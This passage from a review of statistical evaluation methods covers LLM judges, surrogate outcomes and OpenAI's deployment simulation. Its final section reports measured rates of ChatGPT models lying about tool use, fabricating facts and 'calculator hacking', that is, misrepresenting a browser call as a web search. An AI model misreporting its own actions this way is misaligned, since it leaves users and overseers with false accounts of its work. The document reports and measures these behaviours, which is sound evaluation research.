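of its tickets. To keep the risk of wrongly approving such an assistant at 5%, the company has to set a stricter limit than 12.4%. If it knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be 11.9% of the 10,000 tickets. Because it has estimated them from 400 labels, the limit is 10.2%.

An assistant with a true success rate of 86% would have an even chance of passing the test if the grader's error rates were known, but it would need a rate of 89% if they were estimated. A test that used only the experts' 400 labels would require about 88%, so the company would do better without this grader. Feng and colleagues derive how good a grader has to be before their test beats human labels alone. In their comparisons, prediction-powered methods detected acceptable systems more often than their test did, but Feng and colleagues prefer to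 model the two error rates because an evaluator can then see what is wrong with a grader.

### Few labels, and graders known only within bounds

The usual formulas for these intervals assume a reasonably large sample. Merad, Martinon and Raki suggest at least about 50 labels, or 50 in each group if the method corrects groups separately. With fewer, they recommend the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in simulations with fewer than 100 cases, although those simulations tested ordinary scores rather than corrected estimates. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15 labels. More complicated quantities need more labels, and *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*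 (2025) found that corrections for regression coefficients became unstable below 200 expert labels.

Sometimes an evaluator knows a grader's error rates only roughly, for example that the specificity is between 50% and 70%. The evaluator can't tell from such bounds alone whether the assistant reaches 85%, but can use them to make an estimate from a small number of human labels less noisy.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by finding the success rate and error rates that best fit all the verdicts, while keeping the error rates within set limits. Without outside information, they take the limits from the labelled data. In the example, where the grader caught 38 of 64 failures, their rule would restrict the specificity to roughly 52% to 66%. They choose limits that should contain the true value only about three quarters of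 the time, accepting some bias in exchange for less random variation.

Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also divided the cases by the judge's confidence. It helped most when there were few labels. Since the squared error of an unbiased average falls in proportion to the sample size, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about a tenth more labels. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants the best single estimate. But a company that has to demonstrate 85% also needs an interval it can trust, and bias makes such an interval harder to construct.

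### How many labels a grader can save

Most teams report how often a grader agrees with people. In the example the two agree on 90% of tickets, but a grader that passed everything would reach 84%. The saving in labels depends instead on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of verdicts. Under the tuned version, each label does the work of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N + n}}$$

labels. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.36, which gives 1.53. Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth the trouble when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2, so this one is in between. Marking more tickets automatically would hardly help. As $N$ grows without limit, the factor rises only to $1/(1 - \rho^2) = 1.57$, so an unlimited number of automatic verdicts would be worth about 13 more expert labels than the 10,000 the company already has.

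Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator can beat $1/(1-\rho^2)$ when both verdicts are yes or no and the method uses nothing about a case except those verdicts. They then show how small this factor must be when the grader is no better than the system it grades. Let $b$ be the system's true success rate and $A$ the share of cases on which the grader's verdict is correct. If

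$$0.5 \le A \le b,$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the grader can at best double the value of each label.

Suppose, for example, that a system gives 90 correct replies out of 100, and a grader judges 90 of the 100 correctly. The grader might simply pass everything, which provides no information. It might do much better and fail all ten wrong replies, but its ten errors would then be correct replies that it also failed. Even for this grader, $\rho^2$ is only 0.44 and each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the grader, because the grader's errors are as common as the failures it is meant to detect.

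The support company's grader doesn't meet this condition. It is right on 90% of tickets and the assistant on about 84%, so the limit of two doesn't follow from this theorem. A more general version covers a grader that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than 1, and gives a limit of $2/\varepsilon$. Here the grader makes 10 mistakes per 100 tickets and the assistant about 16, so the limit is about 3.2. The company can ignore this looser limit, because the correlation in its own labelled tickets already limits it to 1.57.

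The theorem applies most naturally when marking an answer is as hard as producing it, for example when the grader answers an exam question itself and compares the results. Marking can be much easier if the grader has the correct answer, the customer's records or a program that tests the outcome. With a grader that disagreed with experts on only 1% of tickets, each expert label could be as useful as up to about 14 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues also suggest that evaluating weaker systems or choosing more selectively which cases to label could save more labels, although in their tests dividing the cases into groups rarely cut the number needed by more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

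Their experiments used models that are now old, but the limit depends on how the grader compares with the system, not on how good either is. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbots' answers, it never reached two. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no grades helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

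### Where the labelled cases come from

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the labelled cases come from the target distribution. Suppose the grader's pass rate is one point too high on simple tickets and 11 points too high on billing disputes, which make up a fifth of live traffic. The overall pass rate is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 11 = 3$ points too high, so 86% should be corrected to 83%. If the experts label only simple tickets because disputes take too long to check, they will subtract only one point, and the assistant will appear to meet its contract exactly, at 85%.

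Labelled sets often arise this way. Arawjo describes people measuring a grader's agreement on a convenience sample, and Kawano and colleagues make a similar point about conversations that reach human graders through complaints. The simplest protection is to pick tickets at random from live traffic and have experts label every one, including the tedious ones. The company can also label difficult tickets more often if it gives them proportionally less weight in the estimate. Merad and colleagues describe a version that sends experts more of the cases where the grader's reported confidence is low. If that confidence is misleading, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

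The 10,000 automatically marked cases have to come from the target too. If they were old test tickets, and the 400 labelled cases were a random sample of them, the correction would remove the grader's bias but leave every other difference between the test and live use. The corrected 83% would be a better estimate of how experts would judge the old tickets.

Even with a properly random sample, engineers need one set of labels to improve the grader and another to correct its scores. If they rewrite the grader's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 400 tickets, it will probably agree with them less on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

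A company that repeats the check also has to allow for the number of checks. If each weekly check uses independent data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% ($1 - 0.95^{52}$). Merad and colleagues include a method whose bounds hold for all the weeks together, so a company can look at the results as often as it likes. The method needs enough labels in each batch for the batch's estimate to be approximately normal.

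### Simulated and real robot trials

Researchers who test robots face a similar problem. A real trial takes time and someone has to reset the objects afterwards, while a simulator can run thousands of trials quickly but gets some of the physics and lighting wrong. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) therefore use real outcomes as the labels and simulated outcomes in place of the grader's verdicts. They run some trials both ways, with the same object in the same starting position, and add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the score from a much larger set of simulations.

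In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to pick up a toy tomato and put it on a plate, and the researchers wanted to know how well it would do with other objects. They combined results for 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation with results for up to 700 more tested only in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding the simulation-only results reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, about the same width as testing 80 real objects without simulation would have given. For a more general robot model, with a correlation of 0.59, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%.

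For the same robot model, the method didn't help when Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and no amount of simulation narrowed the interval. The simulation results reflected the greater difficulty of the fourth position, but they didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three. As with a shortlist of similar assistants, the correlation was much lower over the narrower range.

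The robot experiments also couldn't fully meet the assumption that the real and simulated objects come from one population, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchenware, and the additional simulated objects came from collections of 3D models. The researchers removed models with no counterpart among the real objects, but the statistical guarantee still holds only to the extent that the two sets are alike.

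Newer simulators learn from data how the world responds to a robot. *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts what a robot will see and feel after each action, and its evaluation compares success rates in the predicted world with those in real trials. Similar overall rates are encouraging, but they don't show how many real trials the simulator could replace. Simulated and real trials could both succeed 70% of the time but fail on entirely different objects, and then the simulated results would not reduce the number of real trials needed.

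## Whether an improvement on the surrogate means an improvement in use

Suppose the support company rewrites its assistant's prompt, and a judge rates the new replies as clearer. The company wants to know whether live customers will get their problems solved more often. Medical researchers have studied this kind of question for decades, because they often have to evaluate a drug by a laboratory measurement long before they know whether the drug helps patients.

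Irregular heartbeats are a warning sign in people who have had a heart attack, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with a placebo. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) recounts that encainide and flecainide reduced minor irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. According to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026), thousands of people had died because of this mistake by the time researchers discovered it.

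Other surrogates have worked well. Hsiao and Parast describe how US regulators approved the leukaemia drug imatinib early because of its effect on blood counts, and how it later proved to prolong survival. A surrogate can also improve without any benefit to patients. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) reports that aducanumab reduced plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but didn't help them, and that its manufacturer withdrew it.

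### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace an outcome. Let $T$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. The treatment has to affect $S$, $S$ has to predict $Y$, and

$$Y \perp T \mid S,$$

which means that among people with the same value of $S$, the treatment makes no further difference to $Y$. For the support company, $T$ could be the version of the prompt, $S$ the clarity of the replies that a customer received, and $Y$ whether the assistant resolved the ticket. Two customers who got equally clear replies would then have to be equally likely to get their problem solved, whichever prompt the assistant was using.

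The new prompt might break this condition by making replies longer as well as clearer. Suppose it raises judged clarity by 2 points, and each point of clarity adds 0.5 points to the share of resolved tickets. But some customers stop reading long replies, which costs 1.5 points. The total effect on resolved tickets is

$$2 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. Neither a larger test nor a better grader would reveal the loss, because it could have happened even if the company had measured clarity perfectly and known exactly what clarity is worth.

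Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that Prentice's condition fails whenever a treatment affects the outcome directly, as the longer replies do here, or through something nobody measured. They also warn about common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Customers with simple problems may get clearer replies and also be easier to help, so a company that compared customers with one another could overestimate how much a point of clarity helps.

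Statisticians have found several sets of conditions that rule out the paradox. But Hsiao and colleagues point out that a surrogate can violate them without the paradox occurring, and that checking them requires a study that measured both $S$ and $Y$. They ask instead how far the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to shift in a new study before an apparent benefit became a harm. In the example, the long replies would have to subtract more than one point from the outcome. If several earlier trials exist, Hsiao and Parast use them to estimate how much the relation varies from trial to trial, then simulate the outcomes of the new trial many times. They estimate the risk as the share of simulations in which the treatment does harm.

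A company that has already shown a new version to customers may still have to wait months for the outcome it cares about, such as whether they stay with the company for a year. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* for such cases. From older data, the company learns to predict the outcome from a customer's characteristics $x$ and some early measurements $s$, such as whether the customer confirmed the answer or wrote again within a week:

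$$h(x, s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, S = s].$$

It then calculates this prediction for every customer in a randomised experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect on the outcome. As Margueritte and colleagues explain, Prentice's condition has to hold for $X$ and $S$ together, and the relation in the older data has to hold in the experiment too. The condition is more plausible with several early measurements than with one. For example, if the company also recorded how much of each reply customers read, the index could reflect the drawbacks of long replies. The index can shorten a live experiment but can't replace one, because the early measurements come from customers who have used the new version.

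### Changes as the unit of evidence

An offline test has no customers to follow, so Schultzberg looks at whole changes instead. Each change $i$ has a true effect $\tau_{S,i}$ on the test score and a true effect $\tau_{Y,i}$ on the live outcome. For a new change, the company sees only an estimate $X$ of the first. To decide whether to release the change without a live experiment, it needs to know

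$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid X = x),$$

the risk that a change with this test result doesn't help. The company can learn this risk only from comparable past changes for which it measured both effects. If the effects on the test predict the effects in live use across such changes, the test has trial-level surrogacy.

Prentice's condition doesn't guarantee that an improvement on the surrogate means an improvement in use. Schultzberg constructs a case in which every change raises the surrogate score by one or two points and affects users only through that score, so the condition holds exactly in every experiment. But the effect of a point on users differs between changes. A higher score helps users for half of the changes and harms them for the other half, and the live effect is +1 or −1 with equal probability however much the score rose. Knowing that a new change raised the score by two points therefore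 doesn't help decide whether to release it.

A surrogate can also be ideal for choosing changes even though it fails Prentice's condition. Suppose every change moves the surrogate score and the outcome in live use by the same amount, but each user's score is only a noisy measure of their experience. Among users with the same score, those with the new version will still do better on average, so the condition fails in every experiment.

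### Noise in the record of past changes

Schultzberg works through a case with a log of 200 past changes to a support agent. The true effects on the test score have an average of 0.5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2. The true effects on the resolution rate are much smaller, with an average of 0.05 points and a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between them, $R^2$, is 0.6. But the log contains only estimates, with standard errors of 1 point for the test and 0.3 points for the live experiments. This noise increases the spread of both sets of estimates without strengthening the relation between them, so the observed value shrinks to

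$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{4 + 1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.09} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24.$$

A company that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful test. The correction is to subtract the known noise from the observed variances. The test effects in the log have a variance of 5, of which 1 is noise, and the live effects have a variance of 0.18, of which 0.09 is noise. The covariance, about 0.465, needs no correction if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The corrected value is then

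$$\frac{0.465^2}{(5 - 1)(0.18 - 0.09)} = 0.6.$$

In simulations with 200 changes, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53. The corrected estimates still had a typical error of 0.17, so a single log gives only a rough idea of how good a test is.

The correction can also make a test look far too good. If the company scores the same live conversations it uses to measure the resolution rate, a lucky batch of customers will raise both results. When the errors in the two results had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.6.

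A log that includes only changes that looked promising offline causes a similar problem. For the shortlist of assistants, a narrower range made the correlation look weaker, but here the correction for noise can make it look stronger. In Schultzberg's example, the company ran live experiments only on changes with above-average test results. The spread in those results is barely larger than the noise, so subtracting the noise leaves almost nothing to divide by. The formula then gives an impossible value above 1, which the method reduces to exactly 1, a perfect relation. The company can repair the estimate if it knows the rule it used to choose the changes, but if the screening was informal, it may have no record of that rule.

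### When to release, reject or run an experiment

Once the company has the corrected figures, it can calculate the risk for any test result. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Given a test result $x$, the live effect then has a normal distribution with mean

$$m(x) = 0.05 + \frac{0.465}{5}\,(x - 0.5)$$

and a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. The 5 in the denominator is the variance of the test results including their noise, so a noisier test makes the forecast less responsive to $x$. If the company accepts a 10% risk of a wrong decision, the rule leads to these choices:

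| Change in test score | Expected change in resolution rate | Risk that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Live experiment |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | Live experiment |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Live experiment |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Release |

The exact thresholds are +2.94 points for release and −3.02 for rejection. About 14% of changes qualify for release and 6% for rejection, so the company still has to run a live experiment on the other 80%, even though this is a fairly good test. The released changes raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and about one in twenty of them doesn't help.

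Halving the test's standard error would lower the release threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it would raise the threshold to 5.18. With an $R^2$ of 0.9, the threshold would be 1.85 points, and 43% of changes would need no live experiment.

These thresholds assume that the company knows the averages and variances exactly. Schultzberg also simulated rules that estimate them from a log and are meant to keep the share of unhelpful releases below 5%. With 200 past changes, the average share was 3%, but 13% of the simulated logs produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 100 changes, 20% did. The bell-curve assumption is a bigger worry. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between test and live effects, 26% of the released changes didn't help, although the rule was meant to allow at most 10%. The corrected $R^2$ was still close to its true value, so the company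 couldn't have detected the problem from it.

### A grader that is less accurate on the new version

A grader with the same error rates for the old and new versions does little harm to this method. If it passes 90% of correct replies and fails 95% of wrong ones, Youden's $J$ is 0.85, so it shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size but keeps the signs and the $R^2$ the same. A grader that is slightly less accurate on the new version can reverse the result:

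| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct replies | 63.0% | 65.0% | +2.0 points |
| Passed by a grader that is equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Passed by a grader that recognises only 87% of the new version's correct replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

This might happen if the new version phrases its replies in an unfamiliar way. A grader could also favour replies from its own model, so a company that changes models should be especially careful. Testing on more tickets would only make the company more confident in the false loss. If the company knows only that the grader's error rates for the two versions differ by at most three points, an observed loss of 0.25 points could mean anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

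The remedy is to have experts label replies from both versions and estimate the grader's error rates separately for each. But detecting small differences in accuracy requires many labels. If the grader's accuracy on correct replies fell from 90% to 87%, the experts would have to identify about 900 correct replies from each version for the drop to equal two standard errors.

### Different kinds of change in one log

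A company with few past experiments will be tempted to combine them all, which can create a relation that doesn't exist for any one kind of change. Suppose half the changes in a log are cost-saving measures that lower both the test score and the resolution rate by 3 points on average, and the other half are model upgrades that raise both by 3. Within each group, the effects vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a change with a better test result is no more likely to have a better live result. The combined $R^2$ is

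$$\frac{(3 \times 3)^2}{(1 + 3^2)(1 + 3^2)} = 0.81.$$

The test can distinguish upgrades from cost-saving measures, which the engineers could do without it, but it can't help them choose between two upgrades.

Schultzberg simulated a milder version, in which $R^2$ was 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model replacements and 0.27 for the two combined. When the company applied the combined rule to model replacements with a 5% limit on risk, 10.6% of those it released didn't help. Under a rule based only on model replacements, the required gain would have been 13.5 points, and all of them would have gone to live experiments. The company therefore has to define its groups before it looks at the relation, even though smaller groups give less precise estimates.

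### A test on 183 headline changes

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a US media site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. After exclusions for faulty randomisation and too few views, 183 pairs of headlines remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it conveyed what the reader would get.

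Noise in the two measurements would have lowered the observed $R^2$ only to about 68% of its true value, and the $R^2$ corrected for that noise was still only 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points, more than the scale allows, so none of the 183 changes qualified for release under the rule, and all of them would have gone to live experiments.

The rule released nothing, which is what it should do when a test doesn't measure what the company wants. A headline can attract clicks by withholding the point, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict them. The result doesn't mean that a language model can't predict clicks, because GPT-4o-mini was asked to rate clarity, not to pick the headline readers would choose. Clarity might still matter for particular kinds of headline change, but each of the ten kinds had only 9 to 27 pairs, too few to tell. With no releases, the experiment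 also couldn't check whether the rule keeps bad releases below its limit on real data.

### Offline and live effects in deployed products

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the largest comparison of offline and live results from 2026. It uses 27 live experiments with a conversational assistant, which gave 489 comparisons between a new version and the current one. In the offline test, each version responded at a chosen point in each of 4,832 past conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours. The live experiments measured user engagement over seven days.

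The researchers also built a formula that combines the classifier's score with three other features, one of which is whether the new version's model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current version's. They fixed the formula before applying it to later experiments. The main check used 113 comparisons from eight of those experiments, and 68 of the comparisons had a clear live effect.

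| | Classifier's score alone | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear effect | 72 | 75 |
| Live effect in the same direction | 24 | 58 |
| Live effect in the opposite direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear live effect | 17 | 17 |

Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers. In these comparisons, 31 of the 32 predictions from the classifier's score were in the wrong direction, while all 33 from the formula were correct. Li and colleagues had traced this correction to the information about tiers in an earlier batch of experiments. Within a tier, the score gave 23 correct predictions and the formula 25, and neither gave any in the wrong direction. A higher score was therefore a good sign within a tier and a bad sign between tiers. This is a real example of why a company shouldn't combine different kinds of change.

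The study is good evidence that a fixed formula can predict the direction of live effects in experiments that hadn't yet happened. It is weaker evidence for using the formula as Meta does, to choose between training checkpoints and between prompts. Those choices mostly involve models of the same tier, where the formula has no established advantage over the raw score. Many of the 113 comparisons also share a control group, so they aren't independent, and the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the outcomes. They acknowledge that engagement is a questionable target, since a user may return within six hours because the first answer didn't work.

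The developers of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, found much less agreement when they compared five offline benchmarks with 20 live experiments in two phases of development (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). None of the correlations they show was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models that more often made no suggestion tended to leave programmers with more accepted code in the first phase but less in the second. Models with higher scores on a benchmark of common editing situations had more suggestions accepted, but also more dismissed, perhaps because the benchmark partly rewards making more suggestions.

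One benchmark did better. It estimates how often programmers would accept or reject a model's suggestions, and a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections went with fewer dismissals in both phases (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45). Each correlation comes from about ten experiments, so the true relation could be much stronger or weaker. The correlations also use raw estimates, uncorrected for noise. The live results had margins of error of around six or seven percentage points for the number of suggestions shown or accepted, so weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are poor.

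The same project shows that testing the model alone can leave out a lot. When Gong and colleagues put their final model into Copilot, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the previous models. When they combined the same model with changes to how the editor displays suggestions, programmers dismissed 10% fewer. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the twelve outcomes measured. But in a separate comparison with the model held fixed, hiding suggestions that programmers had already ignored cut dismissals by 22%, a change that would not have affected the model's benchmark scores.

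Results from other products are more encouraging. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), a language model's relevance ratings improved along with clicks and purchases, though the link was weaker for a system that its developers had tuned on engagement signals. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall rating of product strategies and their live results, so the ratings account for about 45% of the variation in those results. A randomly chosen strategy that helped had about an 87% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen one that hurt.

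Even within one company, similar offline improvements can come with very different gains in use. The best variants of Nubank's card-delivery agent cut failures in offline tests by 20 to 25 points and raised customer satisfaction by 37. For the bank's debt-management agent, Gupta and colleagues report that failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, failures fell by 15 points on one criterion and 11 on another, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The agents had different starting points and tests, so these figures don't show which improvements mattered most, but Nubank couldn't have used the relation between failures and satisfaction in card delivery to predict the benefit of a change to the credit-limit agent.

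### Random audits of untested decisions

Once the support company adopts a release rule, it stops measuring the live effects of changes it releases or rejects without an experiment. In the worked case, new live results come only from changes with test results between −3.02 and +2.94 points. Schultzberg proves that these live results are compatible with any share of bad releases above the upper threshold, from none to all, so the company can't use them to check that the rule still works.

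The relation may well change, especially if engineers learn to make changes that score well with the grader without helping customers. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, test gains beyond two points reduced the benefit to customers instead of increasing it. The company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them didn't help, three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor on the remaining live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations, although some of the affected changes were in those experiments.

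The remedy is to run live experiments on a random sample of the would-be releases anyway. As with the tickets that experts label, the sample must be random so that the audited changes represent the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of the simulations, typically three or four periods after it began. The company then returned to live experiments for every change. It can audit rejections in the same way to find out how many good changes it is throwing away.

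An audit needn't delay a release, because the company can give the new version to most customers and keep a small random group on the old one. For 100 changes in the worked case, the rule avoids about 20 live experiments, but auditing 40% of the 14 releases adds back five or six.

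## Replaying past use with a new model

When the support company has a new assistant to test, it already has thousands of real conversations with the old one. Engineers can cut a conversation off after one of the customer's messages, let the new assistant write the next reply, and grade that reply. Meta's researchers tested new versions of their assistant on past conversations in a similar way. OpenAI uses the method to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model will misbehave, and has compared some of its forecasts with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

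### From old conversations to a forecast

Let $Y$ be the model in use and $X$ the candidate that may replace it.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. $X$ writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
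3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Researchers fix the grader's instructions for each category of misbehaviour, including any new ones. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases $X$, the same grader marks real conversations with $X$, and researchers compare the two rates.

The forecast depends on four assumptions:

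- *Users bring the new model the same requests.* If $X$ is better at programming, people may ask it for more programs, and old conversations will contain too few.
- *The environment is the same.* $X$ needs the instructions, tools and search results that it would have in the real product.
- *One response is enough.* Nobody answers $X$'s response, so the simulation can't show a problem that develops over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But they were forecasting faults in single responses, and the support company's contract depends on how a whole conversation ends.
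- *The grader is sound.* The same grader marks the simulated and the real responses, so comparing the two rates won't reveal an error that it makes equally often on both. A forecast of 20 flags per 100,000 responses can come true exactly even if half the flags are wrong.

### The test on ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

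There were 60 forecasts, 20 rates for each of the three later releases. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the real rates was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation with the published rates is about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. A harder test is whether the simulation can predict changes in these rates between models.

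Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the harmful-content categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten changes and the difficult prompts on seven. Evaluators also don't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 changes matter too. The simulation got 20 of those right and the difficult prompts 16.

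The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some clear successes and some large errors. These are rates per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
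| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become rare, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far people can rely on the method in its current form.

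They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, and the data did not support it ($p = 0.66$). They scored a predicted rate $p$ against $K$ flagged responses out of $N$ with the negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is lower for better forecasts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its success with lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking tipped the balance against it. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate had changed less. This pattern is partly automatic, since a forecast of no change is bound to do well where little changes.

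### How far the forecasts were blind

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore made its main forecasts without knowing the real rates, but not entirely before the release.

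After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in each of the two methods they were comparing with the simulation. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the comparison with difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the correction. Williams and colleagues say the last figure shouldn't count as confirmation. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they give the weakest evidence that the simulation was better.

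The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before the model's release. This is encouraging, but it is a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about when it ran the check.

### Changed conversations or an imperfect environment

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes for GPT-5.4 with an additional simulation, in which the model answered prefixes from its own real conversations. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate of some misbehaviour, and let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate when $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with $Y$. Then

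$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)} \times \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)}.$$

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, the environment is the same and only the conversations differ.

Suppose 10% of the new assistant's live replies are bad. In simulation, 7% are bad on prefixes from its own conversations and 8% on prefixes from the old assistant's. The simulated environment multiplies the forecast by 0.7, and using the old conversations multiplies it by about 1.14, for a combined factor of 0.8. The overall error is smaller than the error from the environment alone because the two errors partly cancel.

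For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

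Developers may be able to reduce errors caused by changes in what users ask by replaying the most recent conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one release to the next. But OpenAI also changed the model's instructions and other settings during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't explain all of this variation.

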